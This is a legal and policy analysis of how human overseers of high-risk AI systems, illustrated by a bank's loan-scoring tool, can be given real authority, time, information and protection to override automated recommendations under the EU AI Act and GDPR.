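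*SCHUFA* concerned a score that one company sold to another, and it doesn't settle what happens when a bank runs the software itself. But the Court looked at the score's actual influence on the outcome, so a bank that pointed to its overseers' formal powers could expect to be asked how often they use them.

The most detailed recent guidance comes from the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. It isn't binding under EU law, but it addresses the same problem. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK data protection regulator, asks for a reviewer with "discretion and authority to alter the decision". The reviewer must check every decision, not just a sample, before the organisation applies it, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part. The draft dates from March, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published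 on 13 November, still lists its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

The ICO's draft is stricter on timing than Article 14(4)(d). An overseer who can reverse a refusal only after the refusal letter has gone out might have one of the powers the AI Act lists, but the decision would still count as solely automated under the draft.

The regulator has also looked at employers' use of recruitment software. Most of the employers it dealt with believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that they were making solely automated ones, according to ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. In its case study, a manager has access to every candidate's score and answers and has been trained to review them all, but reads only the "green" candidates properly and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. ICO treats these rejections as solely automated. The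 manager has the authority to change any of them, which is necessary for meaningful involvement, but never uses it for the "red" candidates.

As early as 2019, the ICO said that reviewers should have the authority to override a decision and be confident that nobody will penalise them for it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

The most recent work in the EU is by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) uses Article 14 of the AI Act to help explain what human intervention under the GDPR should involve, so the two standards are already influencing each other. The final guidance followed in July 2025 and requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch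 Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

The same authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026. Uber had automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber said it would appeal.

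The fine shows that breaching Article 22 can be expensive, but it doesn't establish how much authority a reviewer needs, because the regulator's complaint was that adequate review was missing. Under the GDPR, an organisation that finds human review too costly can still try to fit within an exception and offer human intervention after the decision, whereas the AI Act has no such alternative to assigning an overseer.

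### Two people whose refusal counts in law

In some older fields, one employee's professional judgement has legal consequences. A pharmaceutical company in the EU can't put a batch of medicine on the market until a Qualified Person has certified it. The company must have this expert, who is often an employee, to hold a manufacturing licence. Directive 2001/83/EC sets these rules and applies until the replacement that EU negotiators agreed on in December 2025 takes effect.

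Under Article 51 of the directive, the Qualified Person must ensure that each batch complies with the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation, and must certify this in a register. The company keeps the register for at least five years and makes it available to inspectors. The EU's manufacturing guidelines also call for physical or electronic safeguards that keep uncertified batches out of saleable stock. This arrangement settles the four questions about an override: the power covers every batch, the Qualified Person exercises it by not signing, the register records who signed, and the medicine stays in the warehouse during any dispute.

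A manager who disagrees with the refusal can't certify the batch instead, unless the manager is also a Qualified Person. The company could ask a second Qualified Person to certify it, much as a deployer could look for a third person to confirm a face match. The second Qualified Person would carry the legal responsibility for a batch that a colleague refused, which ought to make them careful.

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on safety at sea, protects the ship's master in a different way, by forbidding others to interfere. Under Regulation 34-1 of its Chapter V, in force since July 2006, neither the owner, the charterer, the company operating the ship nor anyone else may prevent or restrict a decision that is necessary, in the master's professional judgement, for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. An owner who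 orders a ship to sail against that judgement therefore can't justify the order by arguing that the storm turned out to be mild.

A related code on safety management, which Regulation 336/2006 makes binding in EU law, requires the company's own safety manual to clearly state the master's authority, including that the master has "overriding authority" on safety and pollution. Everyone on board and in the head office can therefore read who decides. A bank could do the same now for the people who oversee its AI systems.

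Neither role transfers directly to a lending department. A Qualified Person certifies a batch that may contain many thousands of packs, and can spend far longer on it than the two and a half minutes an overseer has for an application. The master is a senior professional physically in charge of a ship. Both also work under long-established public inspection, so a company that overruled them would risk its licence or the detention of its ship. But the legal techniques don't depend on the status of these people. The law can require a signature before something goes ahead, as it does for medicines, and this technique suits refusing a loan. It can also forbid others to obstruct a decision, as it does at sea, which suits stopping a faulty system.

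### Do these powers still work for AI agents?

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal through a series of their own actions, often using other software. An agent at the bank might collect an applicant's documents, query a credit agency, set the interest rate, send the offer and pay out the money. The agent could finish all of these steps before an overseer had reviewed the first.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to AI agents, because developers intend them to run largely without people. Agents also fail in ways that a supervisor can't catch by overriding a single output. In an experiment they describe, Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and lost money over the month. A supervisor who approved or rejected each sale might have seen nothing alarming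 in any one discount.

A stop switch doesn't help when a system acts faster than a person can react. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car's emergency braking. They suggest "anticipatory" oversight, where a person sets limits in advance, such as how sensitive the brakes are, then inspects the results and adjusts the limits. At a bank that uses an AI agent to decide on loans, overseers might cap the amount the agent can lend or forbid it to refuse anyone on certain grounds. Such limits control the range of possible decisions, but they don't help an applicant whom the agent wrongly refuses within them.

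Speed is a much weaker argument against gates, because a computer can wait. If the agent can prepare a refusal in two seconds but can't send it until a person confirms it, the bank saves less time than it hoped, but the overseer loses nothing. The practical task is to find the few actions that are hard to undo, such as paying out money or sending a refusal, and put gates before them. Someone also has to define a safe state for the stop button before the agent starts work, since an agent that halts halfway through may have paid out a loan without recording the contract.

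Opacity is the harder half of the problem, because a person who can't tell whether a refusal is sound gains little from the right to block it. They can still stop a system whose results look wrong, even if they don't know the cause. Article 14 doesn't relax its requirements for complex systems. Oversight measures must match the system's risks and level of autonomy, and the overseer must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations. If nobody can properly oversee a high-risk agent, the consistent conclusion is that its provider may not sell it for that use. Many agents will fall outside the high-risk category, so Articles 14 and 26 won't apply to them, but data protection law still will. In October 2026, the ICO warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions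 made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

### A model mandate for the bank's overseers

The bank could put the answers in a one-page document now, without waiting for the Commission to define authority, have a board member sign it, and give it to the two overseers and everyone who might want to overrule them. The version below uses a gate for refusals and a protected power to pause the system. Disputes go to the chief risk officer, who in most banks doesn't report to the lending side. The deadlines are illustrative, and a hospital would need much shorter ones.

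1. You may override any recommendation to approve or refuse a loan, or decide an application without using the system. Lending law and the bank's credit policy bind you, but the bank will not make a minimum score from the system part of that policy.
2. Your override takes effect when you enter it with a short reason. Nobody has to countersign it.
3. The bank will not send a refusal until one of you has confirmed it. If you run out of time, the application waits.
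4. Only the chief risk officer may reverse your override. She must do so within two working days, for that case alone, with written reasons, and before the bank and the applicant have signed a loan agreement. Otherwise your decision stands. The head of lending may ask her for a reversal but may not order one.
5. While she reviews a case, the bank sends no decision, tells the applicant that it needs more time, and reports no refusal to a credit agency.
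6. Either of you may pause the whole system if you reasonably suspect that it is malfunctioning or treating applicants unlawfully. You don't need proof. While it is paused, staff decide urgent applications by hand.
7. Only the chief risk officer may restart the system, after answering your concern in writing. She must respond within one working day, and the pause continues until she does.
8. If you warn her in writing of a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, she must decide the same day whether Article 26(5) requires the bank to suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. If it does, the bank will do both without undue delay.
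9. The bank records every override, reversal, pause and restart in the override register, with names, times and reasons. You may read the entries on your cases and add to them.
10. Nobody at the bank may penalise you for using these powers in good faith.

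## Why overseers with the power to override often do not use it

The bank's mandate would let its two overseers reverse a refusal without asking anyone. Several European public bodies have already given staff the power to change automated results, but the available figures suggest that staff rarely use it.

### Override rates in three public systems

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. In Spain, police officers ask women who report violence by a partner or former partner a series of questions, and a program called VioGén turns the answers into a risk score that helps determine how much protection each woman gets. Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending, which informs decisions on leave and parole.

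The Polish figure in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* comes from ministry data. The Spanish figure in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, comes from a 2014 thesis. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported the Catalan figure in 2021.

| System | How often staff changed the result | What has happened since |
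|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | 0.58% of all profiling cases | Abolished in 2019 |
| VioGén | About 5% of risk scores | New version since January 2025 |
| RisCanvi | 3.2% of assessments | Still in use in 2024 |

Later estimates for Poland were higher but stayed below 4%. In 2024, Spanish officials still put the acceptance rate at 95%, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation. That could be a new measurement or the old one repeated. Eticas doesn't say how many scores the thesis covered. The more than 3 million VioGén evaluations it mentions can't be the denominator, because that count runs to 2019.

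The share of cases overridden is different from the share of staff who have ever overridden one. Only 0.58% of Polish cases ended with a changed profile, yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one, which suggests that many knew how to change a profile but seldom did. In 2014 each counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average, so a rate of 0.58% would mean one or two changes per full caseload. Eticas confuses the share of cases with the share of staff when it moves from 95% of cases to "95% of police officers".

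The Polish system ended for reasons unrelated to its override rate. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have set out the personal data the government used, and the government dropped profiling the following year. Spain kept VioGén but revised it after criticism. The new version can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information about her, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Spain's official statistics, the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025), describe the new protocol as in force at the end of October 2025.

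The Polish tool and the VioGén version that Eticas audited both added up weighted answers to a questionnaire. They may be too simple to count as AI under the AI Act, but their users were in much the same position as the bank's overseers.

### Why a low rate doesn't prove deference

Suppose the bank's overseers override 2% of recommendations, or 8 of the 400 a day. If the system gets exactly those 8 wrong, the overseers have caught every error. If it gets 40 wrong, they have missed at least 32. The bank would report the same 2% in both cases.

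To tell the two apart, someone has to estimate how many recommendations were wrong, which the override rate alone does not show. The bank could have an experienced loan officer decide a random sample of applications without seeing the system's score, then compare those decisions with the system's recommendations.

In Spain, about 8% of women whom VioGén scored as negligible risk and 14% of those scored as low risk reported further harm, according to the Interior Ministry. The New York Times found, in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed, that 55 of the women had received one of those two scores. These figures are a good reason to worry about the scores, but they don't show how many of the errors an attentive officer could have spotted at the time. Because a low score doesn't mean no risk, some later violence would occur even if every score were right.

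Limits on the power to override can also keep the override rate low. Eticas reports that officers could raise a VioGén score but not lower it. If so, an officer who thought a score was too high had to leave it unchanged, and the case counted as acceptance.

The rule may have been less clear in practice. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which VioGén gave a woman a "low" score and officers of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, changed it to "not appreciated", the lowest level, without making further enquiries. In 2020 Spain's National High Court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her properly. Either the rule changed between versions or the officers broke it. The case also shows that an override can make things worse.

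Staff can also change a result without overriding it. Counsellors entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions in the Polish questionnaire. One question listed 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to take up work, but homelessness wasn't among them. One counsellor told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's only problem was the lack of an address. Choices like this could change the profile but did not appear in the override statistics. An overseer at the bank could do the same by correcting an applicant's income and running the score again.

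Still, the Polish evidence points to reluctance. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that, in an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff considered the tool useless in their everyday work. People who think a tool is useless but still accept more than 96% of its results probably don't do so out of trust.

The working conditions suggest a better explanation. Counsellors could accept a profile without explanation, but to change one they had to type a justification, which took time and might attract the ministry's attention. The software also displayed a highlighted reminder that it recorded every change. Most interviews in 2015 lasted four minutes at most, so even a short justification made them noticeably longer.

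*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) attributes overseers' reluctance to override partly to policy and organisation. It also found that staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) adds professional norms and technology as reasons. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human attention and judgement. If she is right, training people to resist automation bias would fix only part of the problem.

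Not every override in Poland would have helped the person concerned. In its training material, the ministry told counsellors that they could change an unemployed person's profile if the person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. A counsellor who did so might move someone into the third profile, which closed off most forms of help and allowed no appeal.

### When following the system becomes a target

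An American lawsuit alleges that an employer went much further than asking for reasons. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, owned naviHealth, whose tool nH Predict estimated how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run form of public insurance mainly for people over 65.

The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the predictions to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, and that it disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the predictions. The news site STAT, citing internal documents and former employees, reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length and later tightened the limit to 1%.

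For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so a case manager who allowed one patient an extra day would miss the target for that patient. If managers measured an average, she would have to shorten someone else's stay to make up for it. Either way, the target could leave staff little room to disagree with the prediction, even if they had full formal power to do so.

UnitedHealth denies the central claim. It says the tool helps staff and families plan care but doesn't make coverage decisions, and that doctors applying Medicare's rules make any decision to refuse coverage.

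In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because the insurer had promised in the insurance documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. At that point no court had found that the staff targets existed or that anyone had lost a job for missing them.

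The plaintiffs also allege that the tool has an error rate of more than 90%, based on how often patients won their appeals. By their own account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of how often the tool was wrong about the other 99.8%.

A US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth refused 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account but doesn't show that the tool or the alleged targets caused it.

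### What experiments have found

It is hard to tell from court cases and administrative records whether an overseer let a wrong recommendation stand because of pressure or poor judgement. In experiments, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can, at least in principle, separate the two.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on human oversight of AI. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some saw recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from a system designed to be fair. The two groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations.

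The participants' oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though participants' own prejudices still affected them. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

This result has at least two possible explanations: the participants may not have noticed the discrimination, or they may have noticed it but thought that correcting it wasn't their job. The interviews make the second explanation plausible for some of them. A bank would need a different remedy for each problem.

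Automation bias appears even where nobody has an obvious reason to please a manager. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose and made a chatbot's advice available. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. The sample is small, but the result suggests that training alone doesn't eliminate automation bias.

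Even a little extra work can discourage overseers from overriding. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. The Polish counsellors faced a similar burden, as well as possible scrutiny from the ministry.

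Accountability can help, depending on what people are accountable for. In a laboratory study of simulated flight tasks, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants they would have to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer automation errors. The Polish counsellors, by contrast, had to justify only their disagreements with the software.

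Evidence from people doing their real jobs is scarcer. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would remain unemployed. The agencies wanted caseworkers to spend more effort on people at risk of long-term unemployment, but left them the final say. The caseworkers updated their beliefs and changed their behaviour, but not in the way the agencies intended. Because the predictions affected how caseworkers spent their effort, a low override rate would be a poor measure of the predictions' influence.

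It can also be hard to say what a correct override is. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studies caseworkers who can depart from an algorithm when assigning job seekers to programmes. She points out that the people at highest risk of unemployment aren't always those whom a programme would help most. A caseworker might make a better assignment by departing from a prediction, even a perfectly accurate one. A bank has a similar problem if its system predicts default accurately but credit policy also requires fair treatment of applicants with unusual incomes.

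None of these experiments varied whether an override was final or whether the person making it could lose their job. Their participants either made the final decision or had no employer to answer to. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on what stronger authority would achieve. A large bank could help fill it by preventing line managers in some randomly chosen teams from seeing who made each override, then checking whether those teams catch more errors.

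### A simple model of the decision

A small calculation helps to separate the causes. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose an overseer at the bank is reviewing a recommended refusal that she believes is wrong with probability p. If she overrides it and is right, she gains B, which could be satisfaction, credit from her employer or the knowledge that she did her job. Whenever she overrides, she loses C through time, paperwork and friction with her boss. If the recommendation she overrides was sound, she loses a further K through blame or damage to her career. If she accepts the recommendation, she gains and loses nothing.

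Her expected gain from overriding is pB − C − (1 − p)K. She overrides when this is above zero, which means when

p > (C + K) / (B + K)

| Situation | B | C | K | She overrides if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding is free and mistakes cost little | 10 | 0 | 2 | 17% |
| Overriding is a nuisance and mistakes hurt | 10 | 3 | 5 | 53% |
| Overriding costs as much as she could gain | 10 | 10 | 5 | 100%, so she never does |

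If the overseer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that an applicant was wrongly refused, she overrides the refusal in the first situation but lets it stand in the second, even though she has the same override button, training and opinion of the case in both.

McLaughlin and Spiess make a related argument with a fuller model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Economists usually treat a recommendation as information, which changes what a person believes. McLaughlin and Spiess add the possibility that it also changes what the person wants, because it becomes a default that the person is reluctant to depart from. A judge may hesitate to release someone whom a tool has labelled high-risk, even if she disagrees with the label. In their model, people with this reluctance follow recommendations too closely and make worse decisions as a result.

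They attribute the reluctance to override partly to institutional factors, such as a wish to avoid audits, and partly to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Employment law can reduce the institutional pressure but probably does little about loss aversion. They propose a system that sometimes withholds its recommendation. If the bank's software gave no recommendation on borderline applications, the overseers would decide them, and nobody could accuse them of defying the system.

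Legal protection against dismissal and other penalties would mainly reduce K. It would also reduce the part of C that comes from a manager's displeasure, but not the time it takes to write a justification. In the second situation, cutting K from 5 to 2 lowers the threshold from 53% to 42%. Removing C instead lowers it to 33%, and doing both returns it to 17%. With these numbers, a bank that protected its overseers' jobs but kept a tedious override form would leave much of the problem in place.

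But K shouldn't be zero. If both C and K were zero, she would override on the faintest doubt. Some wrong overrides do harm, such as by granting a loan the customer can't repay, and an overseer should take that into account. What she personally stands to lose should depend on that harm and not on her manager's preferences. This is a reason to protect overrides made in good faith, as the bank's mandate does, and still hold people responsible for careless ones.

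Changing C or K does not help an overseer who misjudges p. If a refusal has a 60% chance of being wrong but she estimates 5%, she will accept it even in the most favourable situation in the table. The Pakistani doctors seem to have had this problem. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that people can oversee such systems in the way policymakers expect. Job security won't improve an overseer's estimate of p, but better information and enough time for each case may.

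Inattention is another difficulty. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A supervisor whose mind has wandered does not estimate p, so they may miss a risk even if they care about it and have complete job security.

The model also leaves out any penalty for accepting a wrong recommendation. If she faces a penalty of 5 for each error she lets through, the threshold in the second situation falls from 53% to 40%. This is one possible explanation for why accountability for accuracy helped in the laboratory. Accountability for overrides alone raises the threshold, because it increases C or K and leaves wrong acceptances unpenalized.

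### Rules on targets and appraisal

Ordinary performance management can produce the second situation without any threats, especially in a bank, where some mistakes are easier to see than others. If an overseer reverses a refusal and the customer stops repaying, the bank sees the loss and knows who approved the loan. If she confirms a refusal that was wrong, the applicant goes elsewhere and the bank never learns that they would have repaid. An appraisal based on known losses would therefore include her bad overrides but not the refusals she wrongly confirmed.

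For VioGén, the imbalance is partly reversed. A woman's next police report may show that her score was too low, but an officer who prevented an attack by raising a score has no evidence of having done so. Before deciding how to judge its overseers, an employer has to work out which mistakes it can't see.

The bank could add the following rules to its mandate.

1. **No targets for agreement.** The bank sets no maximum override rate, no target for matching the system's recommendations, and no ranking of overseers by either. It sets no minimum rate, because people would meet a quota by overriding sound decisions. The ban also covers the targets and bonuses of their managers, who would otherwise pass the pressure on.

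2. **No targets with the same effect.** An override usually takes longer than an acceptance, so a target for applications per hour discourages overrides without mentioning them. The same goes for a bonus tied to low loan losses. The bank may measure speed and losses for the department as a whole, but it does not use them to judge an individual overseer.

3. **Reviews of acceptances as well as overrides.** Every quarter, an experienced loan officer from outside the lending department decides a random sample of applications without seeing the recommendation or the overseer's decision. The sample includes refusals that the overseers confirmed. Gaube and colleagues define good oversight as reducing both the risks from the AI system and those that human intervention introduces, and a review needs both kinds of case to measure that.

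4. **Judgement by what the overseer knew.** A reviewer asks whether the decision was reasonable on the information available that day. A later default doesn't make an override careless, and a loan that the customer repaid doesn't make it careful. One bad outcome never counts against an overseer by itself.

5. **Similar paperwork for both choices.** The override register needs reasons, but a form that only dissenters must complete would repeat the Polish mistake. The overseer picks a reason from a short list and can add a sentence. She does the same when she confirms a refusal, which would also make automatic clicking a little harder.

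6. **Override rates as a warning sign.** The chief risk officer looks at the rates each month for the team as a whole. A sudden fall could mean that the system has improved, that the overseers are overloaded or that someone has put pressure on them. She has to find out which before she acts. The figures do not go into anyone's appraisal.

7. **Test cases for learning.** The bank occasionally inserts invented applications with known errors and tells the overseers in advance that it does so. The results show which errors people miss, and the bank uses them to improve training and the display. It removes the applications before they can affect a customer or a credit record, and it does not use individual scores for pay, promotion or discipline.

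Some of these rules cost money. Reviewing 100 applications a quarter at 20 minutes each would take the outside loan officer about 33 hours. Confirming refusals would also take longer than a single click. The two overseers have no time to spare, so the bank would have to hire more or accept slower decisions.

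## Time, skills and access to information

The number of extra overseers the bank would have to hire depends on how long a proper review takes. Suppose each of the two overseers has 420 minutes a day for casework, after breaks and meetings. Together they have 840 minutes for 400 applications, or 126 seconds per application. When one is on holiday, the other has 63 seconds per application.

A review that could change the outcome takes longer. The overseer has to open the application, compare the income the software used with the payslip, look at the credit file, form a view and give a reason. If that takes 15 minutes, the two overseers can review 56 of the day's 400 applications, or 14%. The bank could still have them click through the other 344, but that would be hard to describe as oversight.

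### What each remedy leaves unreviewed

The bank can hire people, choose which cases to review, or use the system less. To compare these remedies, suppose the system recommends 120 refusals and 280 approvals a day.

| Remedy | Overseers needed | What nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 15 | Nothing |
| Review the 56 riskiest cases | 2 | 344 cases that the selection rule treats as safe |
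| Review 56 cases at random | 2 | 344 cases, with about 86% of the errors |
| Limit the system to 56 applications a day | 2, plus loan officers for the other 344 | None of the system's recommendations |
| Review every refusal and 20 random approvals | 5 | 260 approvals |

Selecting cases by risk works only as well as the selection rule. Banks would probably pick applications close to the cut-off score, where a small mistake can change the result. But if the software records a monthly income of €3,100 as €310, the score may fall so far below the cut-off that nobody reviews the application.

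Random samples are a poor way to catch errors in individual applications. If 40 of the day's 400 recommendations are wrong, a sample of 56 contains five or six of them on average. But over 20 working days the bank would review 1,120 cases, enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within about two percentage points. Reviewing only risky cases could not provide that estimate, because they aren't typical.

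The provider's manual also requires the bank to check every refusal, so the bank can't review only a sample, whether random or risk-based. Two overseers who spent all their time on the 120 refusals would have seven minutes for each. If they insisted on 15 minutes, 64 refusals a day would have to wait under the bank's mandate, and the backlog would reach 320 by the end of the week. Management would at least see the backlog, but it could easily miss 64 careless confirmations.

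The option in the last row of the table seems the best compromise for this bank. It protects people the system would turn away and still produces some evidence about approvals, which can also do harm if the customer can't afford the loan.

### What overseers need to know and see

Time is of little use to an overseer who can't recognise a mistake. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organisations typically give the role either to experts in the field or to people trained to detect AI failures. The bank's overseers need some knowledge of both kinds. A loan officer knows that a seasonal worker's income drops every winter, but may not know that the provider tested the software on very few seasonal workers.

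*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, suggests that overseers are supposed to compare a system's accuracy with what the provider expected. It assumes that deployers learn the expected accuracy from the technical documentation under Article 11. This seems optimistic, because that article describes the documentation as information for authorities and the bodies that certify systems. The bank is more likely to find the figures in the instructions for use, which under Article 13(3) must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

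The same analysis points out that oversight also covers fundamental rights, which raises the question of whether an overseer has to accept the provider's idea of fairness. An accuracy figure can't settle that question, so the bank has to tell its overseers what it counts as unfair treatment, preferably with examples.

To review a case, the overseer needs the data that went into the score, the applicant's original documents and the main factors behind the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that the system's confidence, the factors driving its output and its limits should be available when the decision is made. A manual on the intranet doesn't meet that standard if the overseer has to leave the case to search it.

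Logs help overseers find problems that no single application reveals, such as a data feed that has been faulty since Tuesday. The bank has to keep its logs, but the Act gives the overseers no right to open them. By contrast, Article 38(2) of the GDPR requires organisations to give their DPOs access to personal data and processing operations.

Sometimes the provider doesn't have the information either. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, studied recruitment software built on another company's general-purpose AI model. They found that the software's provider may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer, which makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the system. Before signing the contract, while it can still choose another supplier,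 a bank should therefore ask what information it will get.

### Does training help people catch errors?

The evidence for experience in the field is stronger than the evidence for courses about AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a great deal, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of those cases wrong.

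A simulation with 20 radiology residents also supports this. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among those with more radiology training as among beginners. The sample was small, and the residents worked from written descriptions, not images.

Neither experiment tested a course on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues with doctors in Pakistan, didn't test one either, because both groups had taken the same course. The trial therefore can't show how many errors, if any, the course prevented.

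The doctors in the trial had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes per case, about six times what the bank's overseers have now. They were free to ignore the chatbot, though about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The group that received flawed advice still did worse than the other group. A 15-minute review therefore gives the bank's overseers a chance to find an error but doesn't guarantee that they will.

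*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a hiring experiment, found that people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates without AI recommendations, but closely followed recommendations that were biased. When the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious bias. That gain is modest, and the test did not teach participants how to spot a system's mistakes.

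For the bank, these results favour choosing experienced loan officers as overseers and then training them on realistic errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong. That sounds sensible, since an overseer who has only seen the software succeed doesn't know what its failures look like. However, none of these experiments tested this kind of training.

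The bank should also check whether the training worked. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways to assess oversight. One is for an auditor to use a checklist to check whether the overseer has received adequate training and has a stop button. The other is to test overseers by having them monitor a system for a set period and counting how many bad outputs they catch and correct.

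A test of this kind would give "competence" a meaning a regulator could check. The bank could require candidates to pass it before they become overseers.

Overseers can also lose their skills through lack of practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the "irony of automation", in which people find it harder to step in reliably as a system becomes more capable, because they get less practice and the remaining failures are rare. The bank's overseers could stay in practice by deciding a few applications a week from scratch, which their mandate already allows, but the bank has to count those hours as part of the job.

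### What the 2026 amendment did to Article 4

The EU relaxed one of its training duties in 2026. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Recital 8 explains that the stricter duty didn't suit every type of organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones.

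The new sentence about guarantees applies only to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, so it doesn't affect overseers' training under Article 26(2). Recital 91 of the AI Act still says that overseers should have "an adequate level of AI literacy". A short online course might be enough for the bank's other staff, but the bank can't assume it is enough for the two people who can reverse a loan refusal.

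Article 4 already applies, but Article 26(2) doesn't cover credit scoring until December 2027. Article 4 is the weaker duty, but it is currently the only one in the Act that requires employers to do anything about training the people who oversee their credit-scoring systems.

### How the EU's data protection supervisor reads "necessary resources"

"Necessary support" is vague, and so is the duty to give data protection officers (DPOs) the "resources necessary" for their tasks. But in December 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, explained how it interprets that duty. EDPS's *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025) doesn't apply to companies, but the rule it covers closely matches the GDPR's.

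| | What the EDPS expects for DPOs | What the bank's overseers might need |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A fixed percentage for part-time DPOs, with regular reassessment | Protected hours, based on a measured review time |
| Deputy | Recommended, though the law doesn't mention one | A trained substitute, so that a holiday doesn't halve the time per case |
| Access | Personal data, processing operations and premises, as far as the tasks require | Inputs, original documents, explanations and logs |
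| Help | Support from legal, human resources and communication staff | A technician who answers the same day, and a contact at the provider |
| Training | Continuous, including how AI systems work | Practice on known errors, repeated after each major update |

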